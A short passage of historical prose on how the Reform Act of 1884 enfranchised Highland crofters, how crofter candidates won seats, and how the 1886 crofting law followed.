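Most of the dependants in the older cases couldn't vote, including the people of Kildonan and the women whose union petitioned Parliament about references in 1896. But the Reform Act of 1884 gave many Highland crofters the vote for the first time, and at the next election candidates who campaigned for crofters' rights won several Highland seats. The law that let crofters stay on their land followed in 1886, when landlords no longer needed their labour.
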